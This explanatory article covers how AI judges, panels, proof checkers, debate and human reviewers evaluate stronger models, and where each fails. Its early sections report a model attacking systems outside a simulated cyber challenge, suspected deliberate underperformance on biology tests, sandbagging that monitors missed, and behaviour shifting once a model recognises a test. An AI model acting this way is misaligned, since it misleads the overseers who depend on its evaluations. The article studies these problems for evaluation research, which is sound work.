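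Studies of other models also disagree about whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one experiment in which open models behaved much the same when they wrote that they were being tested, and another in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become optimistic upper bounds on how safe a model is.

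A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code into someone else's software. It often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and it may have behaved less carefully as a result. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the result. The attacks are still concerning, because a model could mistake a real system for a simulation.

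Tests of ability are open to the same doubt. OpenAI has separate biology tests for two risk levels, High and the more serious Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the newer model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, so their results could differ even if the model did not underperform on purpose.

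Sometimes it is right to discard a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of a test designed to provoke Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail and other crimes. The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real situation.

Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both Astra and Sol continue it with simulated tools. A judge model was given the real continuation and Astra's simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked Astra's 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

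Even here, Astra showed written signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only the tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than the raw scores because it compares the models on the same tasks and excludes the obvious cases of recognition. But the filter can't remove cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

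## What goes wrong when the judge is weaker than the candidate

In the running example, a judge model grades the 300 research plans, which have no answer key. The judge can rank the incumbent and the candidate in the wrong order if both are better than it is, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024).

Suppose an evaluator grades a test of 100 yes-or-no questions using the judge's own answers as the key. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 10 more. Because each question has only two possible answers, A's 15 wrong answers all match the judge's and earn credit, so A scores 95. B is more accurate but scores 90, because it shares only 10 of the judge's mistakes.

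A perfect model would score 80 on this test, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100. Once a model gets right everything the judge gets right, each further improvement lowers its score by a point. A pipeline with this judge would choose A over B, whichever model it was already using.

Real models come close to this pattern but don't fit it perfectly. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that when one classifier is more accurate than another, it is usually right on most of what the weaker one gets right. They also had Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, grade the test's ten best models. Its grades scrambled the models' order without fully reversing it.

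### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often justify using a judge by its agreement rate, the share of its marks that match the truth. In the example this is 80% for both models, but the judge's errors raise only A's score. Of the 20 wrong marks on A's answers, 15 are too generous and 5 too harsh, which adds 10 points. On B's answers there are 10 of each, so they cancel out.

If a judge's agreement rate is *a*, a share 1 − *a* of its marks is wrong. In the worst case, all these errors go in the same direction, so a model's score can be too high or too low by 1 − *a*. The errors could raise one model's score and lower the other's, so the judge is certain to rank the two correctly only if the true gap exceeds 2(1 − *a*). That threshold is 40 points at 80% agreement and 30 points at 85%, the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with experts on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The two models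 in the running example are 2 points apart, so the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each model's answers to guarantee their order.

Most judges do better than this worst case. If a judge were right on only 60 of the 100 questions, but its errors were unrelated to the models' errors, A would score 57 on average and B 58. B would still correctly rank above A, though by a smaller margin. Dorner and colleagues confirmed this on MMLU with an artificial judge that was right 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, so the pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number.

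A judge that guesses at random can also have high agreement. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts are correct 82% of the time and the average score is correct, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. It is more useful to report separately how many right answers the judge accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. The random judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 10% of the wrong ones. The judge in the yes-or-no example accepts 80 of B's 90 right answers and rejects none of its 10 wrong ones.

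### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

An evaluator can measure a judge's bias and subtract it. The judge grades many answers, and experts grade a small random sample of them. If the judge gives a candidate 95% overall, and the experts' marks on the sample average 10 points lower than the judge's, the corrected score is 85%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right score on average, however biased the judge is.

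The amount of expert work it saves depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's marks *j* and the true marks *s*. Suppose the judge has graded so many answers that its average mark is known almost exactly. Its average on the experts' sample will differ a little by chance. If the sample contains more answers than usual that the judge likes, the experts' average is probably a little high too, so the evaluator subtracts λ times the judge's excess. With *n* expert labels, the variance of the result is

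(Var(*s*) − 2λ Cov(*s*, *j*) + λ² Var(*j*)) / *n*.

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(*s*, *j*)/Var(*j*), where it equals Var(*s*)(1 − *r*²)/*n*. Expert labels alone would give Var(*s*)/*n*. Adding the judge therefore reduces the variance as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by 1/(1 − *r*²), which is 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.96 for 0.7. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when answers are either right or wrong and the experts label a random sample.

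They also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers. Let *b* be the share of answers the model gets right, and assume that both the model and the judge are right at least half the time. The argument has three steps:

1. Let *R* be the probability that an answer is right once the judge's verdict is known. The variance that remains is *R*(1 − *R*), with an average of *V* over all answers. The saving factor is the original variance divided by what remains, or *b*(1 − *b*)/*V*.
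2. Now guess whether each answer is right by drawing at random, saying "right" with probability *R*. The guess is wrong with probability 2*R*(1 − *R*), or 2*V* on average.
3. No guess based on the verdict can be right more often than *b*. Believing every verdict is right at most that often, and assuming that every answer is right succeeds exactly that often. So 2*V* is at least 1 − *b*, and the saving factor is at most 2*b*.

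The limit is 1.64 for a model that solves 82% of its tasks, like the candidate in the running example, and approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect model. Suppose a nearly perfect model fails 10 of 1,000 tasks, and the judge marks 10 answers incorrectly. At best, the judge catches all 10 failures and also rejects 10 good answers. A rejected answer then has only an even chance of being wrong, so the experts still have to find out which rejections are correct.

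In the yes-or-no example, the judge saves almost no expert labels. The only answers it rejects from A and B are correct. The factor is about 1.01 for both models, so 1,000 expert labels used with the judge are equivalent to roughly 1,010 without it. On yes-or-no questions, the factor cannot exceed 1.125 for any model that correctly answers everything the judge does and more.

### The factor of two in practice

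Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which real models acting as judges could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench. On MMLU, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. They also cite earlier debiasing studies in which the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

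When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the saving rose for every model tested. It remained below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. When the judge gives probabilities, the proof of the limit covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

The limit also assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If checking is much easier, a judge can be more accurate than the model even if it couldn't do the task itself. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model raises the limit to 4, and one that makes a tenth as many raises it to 20. It is uncertain whether checking a research plan is that much easier than writing one, though methods such as debate and trained critics are meant to make checking easier.

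Experts could also sample more heavily from subjects where the judge is less reliable. The limit could then fail in subjects where the judge is stronger than the model, but this seems rare. The factor stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, and exceeded 2 in only six even when Claude judged GPT-4.

Another option is to accept a small bias to reduce noise. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the expert labels to estimate how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. They then keep both rates within plausible ranges while fitting them to all the data. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, roughly what 1.4 times as many labels would achieve. The gains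 were largest when labels were few.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

Debiasing corrects a model's average score, but a pipeline may also ask a judge to pick the best of several answers to one question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, even though GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

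Most of the correlation came from differences between questions. Both sets of scores were low on questions that every model answered poorly, but that agreement doesn't help choose among four answers to the same question. Within a question, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same question tied about two thirds of the time. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, the pipeline picks at random and gets 0.74 on average.

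Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better worked much more often than having it score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both improvement figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. When the separate scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect differences that did not show up in its scores. In stricter tests with four answers, direct comparison did not always help.

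Comparing an incumbent and a candidate on the same tasks also depends on the judge telling their answers apart. The judge's random mistakes average out over many tasks, so they mainly make the test less sensitive. A systematic preference for one model's answers remains however many tasks there are.

### Trained judges go out of date

Developers often fine-tune a small model as a judge because it takes little compute to run and can match a larger one on the answers it was trained on. But after every promotion, the judge grades a different model's answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges grade answers from newer, stronger models.

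One study used olympiad-style maths problems with known answers and sorted nine models into two groups. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained three models as judges on the weaker group's answers, using three training methods for each. The judges had to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same model. All nine judges did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on the stronger group's answers than on the weaker group's.

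Training the judges on the stronger group's answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most of these judges then did worse on the weaker group's answers than on the stronger group's, so judges struggle partly because the answers are unfamiliar, not only because they come from a better model. Further training an existing judge on the new answers also reduced its loss of accuracy, from 5.5 points to 2.9 for the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B.

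Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points. A pipeline that replaces a saturated test with new questions should therefore recheck its judge's accuracy.

The fix requires correct verdicts on the new model's answers. Singh and colleagues had an answer key, so they could produce as many as they needed. For research plans, experts would have to grade each new model's work, which is the labour the judge was supposed to save.

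### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that language models rated their own texts higher than other texts that people considered equally good. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better or because it is biased towards them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to distinguish the two. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. Harmful preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, appeared mainly on tasks the judge did poorly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely to favour it. Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced this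 bias.

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be biased towards itself, because if it can't solve the problem, another model's wrong answer might fool it just as easily. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model and measured how much the judge's verdict changed. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference on average.

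The remaining preference was sometimes substantial. On a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5 judges with up to 3 billion weights showed no extra preference for their own inferior answers. The extra preference was 4.9 points with 7 billion weights, 9.2 with 14 billion, and 11.9 with 32 billion. One model family on one test is too little to establish a trend, but the result fits the 2025 finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more.

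Studies of newer models disagree about whether judges favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 appeared to favour its own work in the raw scores and Grok 4.3 appeared to mark its own down, but the apparent self-preference disappeared with proper controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where each judge ranked its own answers to medical questions with where other judges ranked the same answers. Every judge placed its own answers higher than the others did. The effect was largest for two GPT models, which came only second and fourth in overall performance. The amount of bias depends on the task and the measure, so a developer can't assume that a figure from one study applies to another judge.

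Judges can also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from other models in those families, so no judge graded its own answers. Each family's answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. All the judges saw the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges gave about twice the probability, per token, to text from their own family.

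Which model this bias favours depends on the judge. If the incumbent is also the judge, it may favour its own answers and block a better candidate. If the judge is more closely related to the candidate than to the incumbent, it may favour the candidate and promote it wrongly. When all three models come from the same family, some of the preference should cancel out. Otherwise, a preference of several points could easily decide the result when two models are as close as those in the running example.

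The order of the answers also causes errors. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Asking the judge in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any real judgment on those pairs.

### Errors the judge shares with the candidate

Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most obvious self-preference, but the judge may still share the candidate's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

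Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues studied more than 100 open models and also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even between developers.

Kim and colleagues also used each company's most accurate model as a judge and its answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had missed. These real models showed the same pattern as the yes-or-no example. A pipeline that used such a judge would become more likely to reject improvements as its candidates overtook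 the judge.

### When a panel of judges helps

Having several judges vote, the usual remedy for a weak judge, improves accuracy only if the judges make different errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

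*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

A panel whose judges have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, no matter how many judges it has. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

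The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the 94% expected from independent judges.

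The correct answer here was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli got a similar effective number on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of older open models with panels of recent frontier models. They used 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF:

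| Panel | Effective judges on RewardBench | RewardBench: average member | RewardBench: majority vote | PKU-SafeRLHF: average member | PKU-SafeRLHF: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| All six frontier models and the five open ones | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

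Voting helped the five open models more than it helped either all-frontier panel, because the open models made more errors and shared fewer of them. The errors of the three frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was less accurate than their average member.

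The errors of frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding the open models doubled the effective size of the frontier panel. On RewardBench, the mixed panel still did worse than the three frontier models alone, because the independent votes came from much less accurate judges. The mixed panel did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the open models were nearly as accurate as the frontier ones, though its lead could be due to chance with only 300 pairs. A new judge therefore helps most if it is about as accurate as the others but makes different mistakes.

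*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check labels for an online shop. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any single member. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

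A panel can also be a sensible choice when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli could identify the best member only by checking every judge against the answers, and a developer who can't do that might pick the worst one. Drawing the panel's members from several families also limits how much any one family's preference affects the result. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the make-up of a balanced panel changed 18.5% of outcomes.

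A panel can't provide an independent check on errors that all its members make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a small specialised judge made 84 errors with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models repeated every one of them, even when the models put more effort into reasoning. Unanimous approval is especially weak evidence of correctness when the candidate's answer contains a mistake that current models tend to make.

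Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a small lead look certain. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference was significant when a test treated all ten votes on a question as independent, but not when it counted each question once. If ten judges grade each of the 300 research plans, the evaluator still has 300 results, not 3,000.

Suppose three judges now vote on the 100 yes-or-no questions. Each judge is wrong on 20: all three share 15 of these errors, and the other 5 are unique to that judge. The vote corrects the unique errors, so the panel is right on 85 questions. If A is right on exactly those 85, and B is right on those and 5 more, the panel gives A a score of 100 and B a score of 95. The panel is more accurate than any of its members, but it still ranks A above B, the better model.

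Developers can look for shared errors by testing the panel on tasks with known answers, though a low average correlation between the judges' errors can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable. The test tasks also have to cover the kind of work the candidate does. If the judges can already solve all of them, the test won't reveal the mistakes the judges share on harder tasks.

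## What can help a weaker judge

A weak judge can grade a much stronger model if checking an answer takes far less skill than producing it. For example, a program that can't write code or train a model can still run a candidate's code against a set of tests, or measure the loss of a model that the candidate has trained. The factor-of-two limit on saved expert labels doesn't apply to such tasks.

### Proofs that a computer can check

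Mathematics has the clearest cases. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. The kernel can check a proof from any source, even though it couldn't find an interesting one itself.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator transforms the vectors in a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space in which lengths and angles are defined) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, and Claude constructed an operator that has none.

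Specialists had got the invariant subspace problem wrong before. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer to Claude's, then withdrew it after a gap came to light within days (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Claude's proof came with a Lean version that has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean code, which passed three separate checkers.

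People could read those five pages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude's help, is about 17 million lines of Lean. No person could check that much code, but Lean's developers ran the proof through their checker and expressed full confidence in it.

### What a checked answer leaves open

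The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone must still check that the statement means what its author intended. If Claude's Lean file had said "Banach space", a more general kind of space, a correct proof could have established only a known result, because Per Enflo and Charles Read built such operators in the 1980s. Go Check Yourself traced every definition in the statement and found that it does concern Hilbert spaces. It also removed the word "closed", which makes the theorem false, and the proof no longer passed.

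According to Anthropic's own files, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains, a separate document lists the differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate. The comparison is easier when a trusted formal statement already exists. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a program could compare Claude's theorem with the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. New problems have no such version, so Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, described in Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, relies on careful human review.

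The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Using different checkers is supposed to protect against this, since they are unlikely to share a bug, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that a second, independent checker also missed the error. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* says that anyone who read the proof could see the cheat, but it also includes a bet that within a year a false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers.

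The developers fixed the Collatz bug an hour after receiving a short demonstration of it. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another bug from that month, which let a malicious program fool the kernel if both ran in the same process. The recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs was not vulnerable. A pipeline should likewise run its checker where the candidate can't interfere.

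Testing code is a much weaker check than proving it correct, because tests try only some of the possible inputs and may themselves be wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI models review all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark. The models flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions, faulty tests and tests that accepted dummy solutions. One test required three files to share a single name, which no real file system allows, so it failed every correct program. The models may have raised some false alarms, but they independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported.

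Even a perfect check certifies only the answer it covers. A model that proves a hard theorem may still delete a user's files or misreport its work. A passed check also doesn't show how many attempts failed first. In the running example, a proof checker wouldn't help with the 300 research plans, because nobody has a formal definition of a good answer for them.

### Debate and critics

A weaker judge can get help from other models. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. This should help if false claims are easier to expose than to defend, because the judge then only has to follow the argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

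Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate suited to grading. A proposer answers a problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Neither model has to defend a position it believes is false. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

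The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well just by approving everything. For the wrong answers, the F1 score is

2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *f*),

where *c* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, *m* is the number it accepts, and *f* is the number of right answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for right answers. If a model is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts everything, the judge is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 44 out of 100.

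| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (proposer, judge) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
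| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. Debate clearly helped the first three judges, cutting the share of wrong answers they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more right answers. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

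Elasky and colleagues find that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held in the three critic-judge pairings where debate helped and failed in the other two. In those two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Both judges also checked less on their own once a critic had spoken.

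The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so they can't be separated to show whether one matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so a broader difference in ability could explain the results.

A single critique accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the judge's score. With the first pairing, the judge scored 66 when it saw only the answer and 69 when the proposer also defended it. Adding one short critique to the answer raised the score to 85, and a full debate gave 83. In all three successful pairings, the full debate and the single critique led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A pipeline that only needs a verdict can therefore skip the later speeches. They might still be useful for training a model, which the experiment didn't test.

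Part of the first pairing's 14-point gain came from a poor prompt for the judge. A simpler prompt raised the judge's score without a critic, which cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. Keeping the original prompt but replacing the judge with the large model used for the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points. Debate scores barely changed in either case. All three successful judges ended up within 3 points of their critics, so a critic seems to raise a weak judge to roughly the critic's level and no higher.

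Relying on a critic is a problem if it has the same blind spots as the candidate. When these critics were wrong, they mostly approved wrong answers. In a pilot on olympiad maths, a critic labelled a derivation "logically sound" although the final answer was wrong. A critic from another model family might catch more errors, but it would still have to be better than the judge.

In the running example, suppose each model writes 100 flawed research plans, and the judge wrongly accepts 20 of the incumbent's and 40 of the candidate's. The candidate then leads by 20 tasks only because the judge missed more of its flaws. If a critic helped the judge catch half of the flawed plans it had accepted from each model, the lead would fall to 10. Before relying on the critic, the developer should check both conditions on some plans that experts have graded. Elasky and colleagues hope that their result carries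 over to work such as research planning, but they tested only tasks with known answers.

### Why earlier debate results were mixed

Much of the early evidence for debate came from reading tests in which the debaters could see a passage and the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped these judges, partly because the debaters quoted the evidence the judge needed. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller or no gains when the judge could see everything. A judge grading a research plan is usually in the second situation, able to see the whole plan but not skilled enough to find the flaw.

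The results also depended on how consultancy was set up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate beat consultancy in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This setup makes consultancy look bad, because a judge who trusts the consultant will be wrong half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own answer, which is a fairer comparison and closer to how a pipeline would work.

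The effect of debate varies with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop could be due to chance. A developer can't assume that a debate protocol that helps human judges or one model will help another model.

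Very weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did about 3% to 4% worse than debate with stronger ones. The result comes from one pair of models, and consensus does not protect against a mistake that both models make.

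### People who defer to the model

Human judges may also trust a model because it is usually right, then look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this in two experiments using two-answer questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three quarters of them.

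In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

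The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and had about 20 minutes for online research. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, so neither group did better than if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers. Participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

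Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that people's own knowledge probably explained much of this success. People could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest. That strategy works less well as models come to know nearly everything their judges do.

Both experiments used models from 2023. Some people caught GPT-3.5 by getting it to contradict itself, and newer models may make this harder by giving consistent wrong answers. But trained experts might do better than the participants, who mostly lacked specialist knowledge.

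Deference is especially harmful when a pipeline has to choose between models. A judge who accepts every answer would give both the incumbent and the candidate full marks on all 300 research plans, so the grades wouldn't show which model is better. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether an oversight method beats deference. A pipeline can do this by adding plans with known flaws and counting how many the judge rejects.

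### Training a strong judge on weak labels

Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker judge's verdicts and then use the strong model as the judge. The strong model (the student) can become more accurate than the weaker judge (its teacher). Suppose the teacher marks thousands of plans as good or bad and gets a random 20% wrong. The student can't predict which marks are mistakes, so the rule that fits the marks best is still the correct one. A student that learned this rule would always be right, even though it would agree with its teacher only 80% of the time.

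A strong model trained on a weaker judge's labels may already have a good idea of what makes a plan work, in which case the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. But if the judge always approves plans with a certain subtle flaw, the strong model can learn that pattern too, and a more capable model may learn it better.

Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

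PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate and the student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 75% with weak labels has a PGR of 0.75.

### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents searched for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, so the student was learning to be a judge.

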